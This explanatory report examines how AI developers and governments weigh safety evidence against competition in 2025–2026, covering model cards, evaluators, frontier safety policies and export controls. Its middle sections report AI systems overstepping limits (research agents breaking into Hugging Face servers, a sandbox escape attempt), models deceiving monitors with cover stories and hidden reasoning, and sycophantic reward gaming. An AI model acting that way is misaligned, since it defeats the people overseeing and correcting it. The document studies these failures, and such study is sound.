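OpenAI considered conflicting evidence and gave more weight to the evidence that turned out to be misleading. By its own account, it launched the update because of favourable user tests, so it would presumably have held the update back without them. This is one of the clearest documented cases of a company deploying a model because of unwarranted confidence in it. However, the case only partly supports critics of safety research, because most of the reassurance came from ordinary product testing. The consequences were also limited, since OpenAI could restore the old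 version in about a day.

A larger A/B test might not have helped. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it suspects that this helped weaken the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also counted these ratings. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will tend to score well on them, so the test was badly suited to detecting sycophancy.

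OpenAI also disclosed that the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. It measured hallucination and deception too, but more to track its progress than to decide on launches. For those faults, dF was probably close to 1 because of how the company had designed its process, without any manager having to ignore anything. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It appears to have kept that promise in September 2026, when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour.

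### Releases without a published safety report

AI companies usually publish a safety report with each major model, called a model card or system card, which describes the tests and their results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, then published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). According to the same article, 60 British lawmakers accused the company in an open letter in August of breaking a public commitment, and complained that the card contained no substantive detail about outside testing.

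Google had called the first release a "preview". The lawmakers asked it to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, which is reasonable, since people are exposed to the same model whether or not the release is called a preview. But Google had told Fortune (2025) in April that it had tested the model before releasing it, and it later said that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the testers. If so, the people who decided on the release could have seen the test evidence beforehand, even though the report came out late.

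xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no report at all. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but did not give the results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Without the results, nobody outside xAI can tell whether it found nothing worrying, found something and accepted it, or ran tests that could not have found much.

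Users soon found faults in Grok 4 that suggest xAI's tests had at least left gaps. When users asked the model for its surname, it searched the internet and answered "MechaHitler", a name an earlier version had given itself. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Elon Musk had said. Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, would not normally reveal either fault. xAI changed the model's instructions after the release.

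OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because its reasoning models were more capable, so GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier. Requiring less evidence for a weaker model may be sensible if the company had already tested a stronger one thoroughly. The argument is weaker if those tests covered a different kind of model, or if a company can avoid publishing a report by deciding where the frontier is.

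A missing report is therefore poor evidence that a company ignores safety results, but it does make the company harder to correct. Outside experts who read about a weak test three weeks after the launch are too late to argue for a delay, and a company has less reason to make its tests convincing if it knows that no outsider will read the results before launch.

Google's reporting has since become more prompt. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of its reports, dates the latest update to Gemini 3 Pro's card to 18 November 2025, the day the model launched, so the card was out by then. The list also includes cards for many smaller models, but it doesn't show whether the testing behind these reports has improved.

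### Evaluators who cannot keep up

In July 2026 some testers said they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reports that researchers often share a single connection to a model with other testers, and that a cap on its use prevents them from running large evaluations in the time they have. It adds that many models score so highly on routine hacking tests that the scores no longer show how dangerous the models are.

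Harder tests can be very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a customer wanted a test in which models must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. When Canal raised this with an AI company, it dismissed the concern and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

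Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said models have also become better at recognising tests. Evaluators then have to guess how a model that recognises a test would behave outside it. He said the short deadlines and limited access arise because companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason not to demand more time, and perhaps to word an awkward finding gently. Either would raise the false pass rate, even if company leaders took every report seriously.

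OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged in a memo that demands on safety were increasing because the company was training models much faster and release cycles "have come down greatly in turn". The memo, quoted in the critical commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, also announced that one vice president would run both safety and research and report to Chen. OpenAI then disbanded its Preparedness team, CTech reported, citing the Financial Times. These changes could make it easier for people with launch targets to overrule evaluators. But OpenAI also slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra that August because of a test result, so evaluators still had some influence.

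David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, resigned from the company and explained why in The Atlantic. Robinson's essay said that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

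Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. A company that does this is responding to evidence, but much of it arrives after the release. That worked tolerably well for the sycophantic update, which OpenAI could withdraw, but it would not work for an irreversible failure. Robinson also argued that current tests can't guarantee that a model will behave safely once it is in use, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*. Because Robinson oversaw the reports, this is strong testimony that the tests are weak, and it implies that leaders who take a clean report at face value will be falsely assured.

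Companies have released some models with adverse safety findings that they published themselves. According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5, a model it sells, tried to escape from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic may have judged that it could contain the attempts, and might have held the model back if the rate had been 15%. The release therefore doesn't show that the finding had no effect on the decision, though critics could still object that a 1.5% rate is too much risk to accept.

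### Use inside the company

OpenAI's clearest failure to act on a warning came during internal use. An unreleased research model undergoing a test of its hacking ability was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report on the events.

About two months before the break-in, an internal OpenAI team noticed that an agent was using a software tool as an improvised message board, and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. The agents went on to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI conceded that,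 with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

In this case, the activity continued despite adverse evidence, but the people on call seem to have misjudged how serious the alert was, and there is no sign that they were worried about a rival. It probably mattered more that a running evaluation continues unless someone makes the case for stopping it. Engineers faced a similar burden before the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that it was unsafe.

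If a safety check applies only to releases, a company can use a model internally without passing it. Internal use often has no launch date or announcement that would force anyone to review the evidence. Testing also involves using the model, so the check may come too late to prevent harm. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, wrote after the break-in that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests.

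Race pressure may also be stronger on decisions about internal use than on decisions about release. A company that holds a model back from customers loses revenue, but its staff can still use the model to build the next one. If they have to stop using it too, the company may fall behind in research. A developer could therefore respond to safety evidence when it decides on releases but hardly at all when it decides on internal use, which outsiders don't see. Companies can extend safety checks to internal use, as OpenAI did when it required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could work with it.

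In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described a growing gap between released and unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote deceptive cover stories to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

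OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It also said it may hold back even when doing so hurts its own interests.

The companies had not released these models, so this testimony is evidence that they held back from public release. The fear about profits is a prediction, although the people making it know the executives better than outsiders do. The report's account of internal use is more troubling, because the companies were still working with models that their own researchers struggled to control. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But staff who saw the same behaviour disagreed about how to respond. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others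 wanted all training of new models to stop.

A company can also respond to a finding about one model without slowing work on later models. OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, while it was still delaying Astra's release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

### Going ahead without false confidence

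That article is mainly about Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon resigned in September 2026 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had grasped it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

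Coxon complained that the safety work could not match the pressure on it, and that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not claim the work was fake. Coxon had little to gain from advertising Anthropic, though some people suspect that AI companies' warnings are really advertising. He resigned two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

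Two people who stayed at Anthropic supported much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, personally put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

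People who think like this go ahead without false assurance. They expect serious danger but think that stopping alone would not reduce it. As in the simplified race described earlier, they could still stop for evidence that their own system is unusually dangerous. The testimony from Anthropic shows that general alarm has not stopped the company, but its four-month hold on Mythos suggests that a bad test result can.

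Their reasoning does depend on another kind of assurance, the belief that their company is safer than its rivals. Safety research could strengthen that belief even if every individual test is right. If the belief is mistaken, it may lead people to join or stay in a race they would otherwise have avoided or left. This effect would be hard to measure because the belief influences careers and company strategy more than any particular release.

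### Why strong safety cases may not arrive in time

A developer could in principle remove most of these doubts with a high-assurance safety case, an auditable demonstration that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Some safety researchers doubt that any company will manage this if AI that outperforms the best human experts arrives within a few years. The company would have to protect the model's weights from the most capable state hackers, which would be very difficult and would slow its own work. It would also have to show that the model is not scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

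To see how demanding this is, suppose a company wants the risk of a catastrophe from scheming to be at most 1 in 500, and its best tests leave a 1 in 50 chance that the model is a schemer. It then needs separate evidence that its monitoring and restrictions would stop at least nine out of ten schemers from causing a catastrophe. It would have to gather that evidence quickly, about a model that may be trying to defeat the restrictions. Earlier AI systems could speed up the work, but the company would first have to establish that it could trust them.

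The same researchers doubt that a company without such a case would wait for one. Waiting might take years, and the company could lose its place among the leaders. A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals could also believe that waiting would do harm, because it would miss the chance to use its own systems to reduce the dangers from theirs. On this view, leaders would probably go ahead even if they thought they were imposing a risk of several per cent. They might stop if the evidence were stark, for example if someone caught a model trying to escape and nobody had a plausible remedy.

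This implies that dF depends on how bad the failure is. A company may ignore missing proof that its model is safe but react to proof that the model is dangerous. If so, tests that might produce unmistakable evidence of danger could change what the company does, while tests that could only help complete a safety case would achieve little.

The events of 2026 fit this argument fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after incidents, but only for weeks. However, OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, so it was responding to a lack of proof of safety. Companies may therefore accept a short delay on weaker evidence than the argument suggests. No company has yet faced a finding that would have required it to stop for years.

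## Do written safety commitments hold when rivals go ahead?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules for handling dangerous models, and each has reserved the option to relax them if competitors don't adopt similar ones. Anthropic came closest to promising an unconditional pause, but it replaced that promise with a narrower one in February 2026. In November it announced that it had met one of the most serious thresholds in its policy, but the policy did not require it to stop.

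### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is a developer's written plan for models that might cause a catastrophe. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests whether its models have reached that threshold. If one has, the developer must act, for example by stopping training, tightening security around the weights or delaying release until it has better safeguards.

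GPT-6 Astra, for example, was the first model that OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level for hacking, according to the company's *Path to Astra*, so it needed stronger safeguards. That rule comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI promises, "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards".

A company with such a policy promises a low dF in the earlier formula, meaning that it will rarely deploy after a bad result. But the promise is voluntary, and the company can rewrite it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. Its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission.

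Anthropic has revised some rules just before it had to apply them. In May 2025, about a week before it launched Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, it narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it made the change because too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. That may be right, and no rival was involved, but the change shows how easily a company can adjust a written standard when meeting it is about to become burdensome.

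### What each company has written about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

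The clause may not last. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), although it was still using the existing thresholds to assess Astra on 1 September.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Google reasoned that they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. It did not attach a list of conditions like OpenAI's. Google has since revised the framework, so the current wording may differ.

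Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The commitment applied whatever other companies did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the February 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update so far.

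The current version, in force since 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does promise to delay in some situations, depending on what its competitors are doing, if the models are "highly capable", meaning that they cross its threshold for automating AI research.

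| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
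| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead and lacks strong safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row, which is inferred from the others, covers the situation that matters most here. If a careless rival is level with Anthropic, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic adds that the policy doesn't prevent it from pausing in other cases, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so. It also keeps some safeguards unconditionally, such as a promise to maintain or improve its protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

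### The case against clauses on rivals

These clauses make race pressure part of the decision rule. Suppose OpenAI finds that a model has a dangerous capability and that its safeguards fall short of the company's own standard. If no comparable system is on the market, OpenAI's policy requires it to wait. If a competitor has just released a comparable system with weak safeguards, the policy may allow a release despite the same test result. The decision then depends on evidence about the rival as well as evidence about the model.

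The argument for relaxing a commitment when rivals go ahead depends on marginal risk, the danger that one more release adds. The argument makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to attack computer systems, an equally capable model with better safeguards may give them little extra help.

The argument for relaxing safety requirements when a rival goes ahead is much weaker for loss of control, because one company's recklessness doesn't make another's model safer. If two companies' models each have an independent 5% chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%. OpenAI says an adjustment to its requirements must not meaningfully increase overall risk, which should rule out relaxing them in such a case if the company applies this condition honestly.

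If ten releases each add half a percentage point of risk, together they add about five points. Each developer could still call its own share negligible by treating the risk from the others as unavoidable.

The clauses could also create false assurance in another way. To apply them, a company needs to know how good its rival's safeguards are, and it may have little reliable information. Leaders who underestimate those safeguards could relax their own when the policy doesn't justify it. A rival that noticed might then do the same.

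Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers saw Anthropic's rewrite of the policy as a broken promise, and that some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies were worthless. Many came to expect some effort from Anthropic, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Tech Trenches similarly criticized a later pledge to slow down only if every rival did, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

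The timing of the rewrite gives the critics some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out confidently. It published the new policy two weeks later. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) includes both events without linking them. Anthropic also gave up the promise before it had been tested, since it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen".

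### The case for them

The old promise may have been less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, points out that earlier versions already let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast". The employee had pushed for the change for about a year, so the Opus 4.6 result is less likely to have prompted it.

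An unconditional promise that a company won't keep can create false assurance. A legislator who believes that developers will stop at a dangerous threshold may see less need for a law requiring them to. If a company instead admits that it will probably continue when its rivals do, the legislator knows that voluntary restraint has a limit. On this view, the rewrite weakened the written commitment but corrected a mistaken belief about what the company would do.

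Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

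Competition alone doesn't establish that a lone pause does harm. In Gan's race model, one lab's restraint still achieved about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. A lone pause does harm only if the company that pauses contributes something to safety that its rivals would not replace. Anthropic believes it makes such a contribution, but every developer has a reason to believe this about itself.

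The disclosure rules are a stronger point in favour of the new policy. If Anthropic judges that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and relies on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the responsible official can normally approve the risk report themselves, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it when the marginal-risk argument plays a major role.

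OpenAI would have to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, which would have a similar effect. Outsiders usually have to guess whether a company went ahead because of the evidence or because of a rival. Under either policy, the company would have to tell them, as long as it admits to itself that it is relying on the clause.

Anthropic was still willing to wait after it rewrote its policy. It kept Mythos from the public for most of the following four months, and later paused some training and held back other releases. But by then its models had become more dangerous, so the old policy might have required longer delays.

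### When Anthropic met its own threshold

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace of progress and on the abilities it expected future models to have, not on anything it had seen current models do. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the statement from an amended securities filing. An earlier amendment had said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

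There are two ways to reach it. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company could observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the previous rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, with further acceleration likely if the trend continues. If a year's progress normally amounts to a ninefold increase in effective scale, a year at the doubled rate would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold increase.

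METR had reported similar evidence five days earlier. After an investigation inside the company, it estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, as Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which do the same in turn.)

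Under its policy, Anthropic plans several measures at this threshold, including ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems search for suspicious activity, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports reviewed by an outside expert. It had launched the security research by April. None of the planned measures requires the company to stop training or using its models until the work is finished.

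The industry-wide recommendations for the same threshold are far more demanding. Under them, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even state-backed attackers could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, that its own chief executive could not misuse them, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic writes that it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Under the logic of the 2025 policy, it would have had to put adequate safeguards in place or stop.

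Even the duties that remain are partly unclear. Anthropic must get a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a highly capable model. Anthropic determined that its overall progress had met the threshold, but the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concluded that this model had not, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both can be true. On a strict reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having any model that triggers the review.

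Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead probably doesn't apply either. It covers models that Anthropic is about to develop, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such evidence is unlikely when the leading American companies are so closely matched.

Anthropic slowed down in some ways that autumn, but it is hard to attribute this to the threshold. On 26 October, it disclosed the delay in training its next model. It had not yet determined that it had met the threshold, though it may have expected to. The 14-day wait before using new models for capability research relates more closely to what the threshold covers, but the policy does not require it.

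Commercial pressure is also unusually strong at this threshold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's October prospectus that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If so, Anthropic's investors are funding a development that its safety policy treats as a warning.

Still, Anthropic could have waited. Its threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so it could have argued either way about whether the threshold had been met. It chose to report an unwelcome finding just before its stock market debut, and the legal risk of misleading investors may have contributed to that decision. The policy therefore produced a public warning that legislators or rivals could act on, but little that would by itself slow Anthropic.

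OpenAI might not have reported anything on the same evidence. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, says that one indicator for OpenAI's critical self-improvement threshold is a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months, compared with Anthropic's doubling. The post estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before this indicator was triggered, and criticizes OpenAI for not defining how to measure it. A company can thus make its policy less responsive by choosing a higher threshold, without mentioning rivals.

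### Why companies can't simply agree to stop

If every developer would wait as long as the others did, the obvious remedy is an agreement. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow development. They wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

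But a private agreement to pause is risky under American competition law. If a court regarded a joint pause as competitors agreeing to restrict output, the pause would be illegal "per se", as Lawfare explains, which means the court would not consider whether it made anyone safer.

The legal risk of a joint pause depends on how companies design it, including how firmly it commits them. Lawfare discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models. They all resume once someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. A binding commitment would give each company more reason to trust its rivals but could also be harder to defend in court.

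Companies may face lawsuits over a slowdown even without a formal agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). This is only an allegation, and executives can support the same policy without having agreed on anything. But if courts accepted the subscribers' theory, a company might hesitate to publish a promise to slow down on the condition that its competitors do too.

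Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reassure companies about sharing test results or safety methods, but it might not protect an agreement to stop training.

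Shared standards would address part of the problem by giving companies a common measure for judging their rivals' precautions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes a starting point. In an essay published the same day, Amodei calls for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". A law would largely remove the antitrust obstacle, since companies that slowed down would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. However, it would bind only developers in that government's jurisdiction.

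## Does rivalry between states override safety evidence?

In 2026 the Trump administration refused to slow AI development in general, saying that another country's developers might overtake America's. Yet in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models three days after their launch, following a report that users could get round the safeguards on one of them. Rivalry with China seems to have made American officials less responsive to warnings about losing control of AI but, if anything, more responsive to evidence that an enemy could misuse a particular model.

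### Why officials might accept more risk

Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang warn that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. They fear that officials will come to think like the people who used the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", who would rather risk nuclear war than lose to communism. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes their warning.

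Leaders don't have to be reckless to race despite an added risk of catastrophe. Suppose that racing makes a country 30 percentage points more likely to develop the most powerful AI first, and that its leaders consider losing half as bad as a global catastrophe. They would then accept up to 15 points of added risk (0.3 × 0.5). If they considered losing only a tenth as bad, they would accept up to 3 points. Fear of the rival raises this limit, as enmity does in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, but a credible finding that racing added 20 points of risk should stop even the more fearful leaders.

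In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He argues that this makes sense only if a lead gained through speed will last, rules slow developers down a great deal, and racing without them makes the country more secure. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That is a good reason not to trade lasting protections for a temporary lead, but someone who fears China could use the same figure to argue that America would lose its lead if it paused even briefly.

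Governments also have reasons to fear a dangerous system no matter who built it. A model that can break into any bank can break into their own country's banks, and foreign spies can use a model sold to the public. A system that escaped human control would threaten the winner of the race as much as the loser. However, Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. If they are right, evidence about hacking should affect government decisions more than evidence about loss of control.

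### An order that shrank

The administration first acted because of one model's hacking ability. In April 2026, after Anthropic restricted Mythos for that reason, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risk to banks, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls off Plans to Sign Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the president's allies then proposed giving trusted security experts access to such models first.

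Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony planned for 21 May. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026).

The draft of the order Trump signed on 2 June had given the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. The signed version allows up to 30 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Concern about the lead over China seems to have cut the time allowed for testing by two-thirds, but not eliminated it.

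Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials measure models' hacking abilities through a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. Developers can then choose to give the government early access. One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. The order also specifies no consequences if the government finds something alarming.

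### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Ten days later, the government showed that it could stop a release without a licensing system. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, but had released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners. *Investor and Informant*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that Anthropic had told the government about Fable's launch several times and heard no objection.

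On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent and other officials to say that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The next evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

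The known evidence was thin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere everything they lost when Fable was withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

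Officials may have had other grounds. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* says the government reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had already used the same technique, but the basis for the suspicion is unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised it. The two sides also describe the final hours differently. Officials said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, while a source familiar with the company's position said it was suddenly given 90 minutes to do so.

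Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, to work with the government on future releases, and to report malicious activity.

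The government responded to evidence here, perhaps too strongly, and accepted a disadvantage in the race with China. Within a day of the order, the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with no regional restrictions and presented the withdrawal as proof that foreign customers could not rely on American models. Its shares closed 33% higher the following Monday. Moonshot released a coding model on the same day. Neither company could have built a model overnight, so the order probably helped their sales more than their research.

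Rivalry probably pushed the government towards withdrawing Fable. Officials used a law meant to keep technology away from foreigners, and their order left Americans free to use a model whose safeguards had supposedly failed. They treated Fable as a weapon that might fall into the wrong hands. Evidence that Fable deceived its developers would have fitted that law much less well and might not have led anyone to call the Treasury.

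Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, but it also sells competing models. At least five other companies contacted officials at around the same time as Amazon. A warning from an interested party can be accurate, but a government that acts within a day has little time to check whether a rival has exaggerated the danger.

### A limited launch for GPT-5.6

OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. The evidence behind the request is not public. Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but objected to "the government picking the customers".

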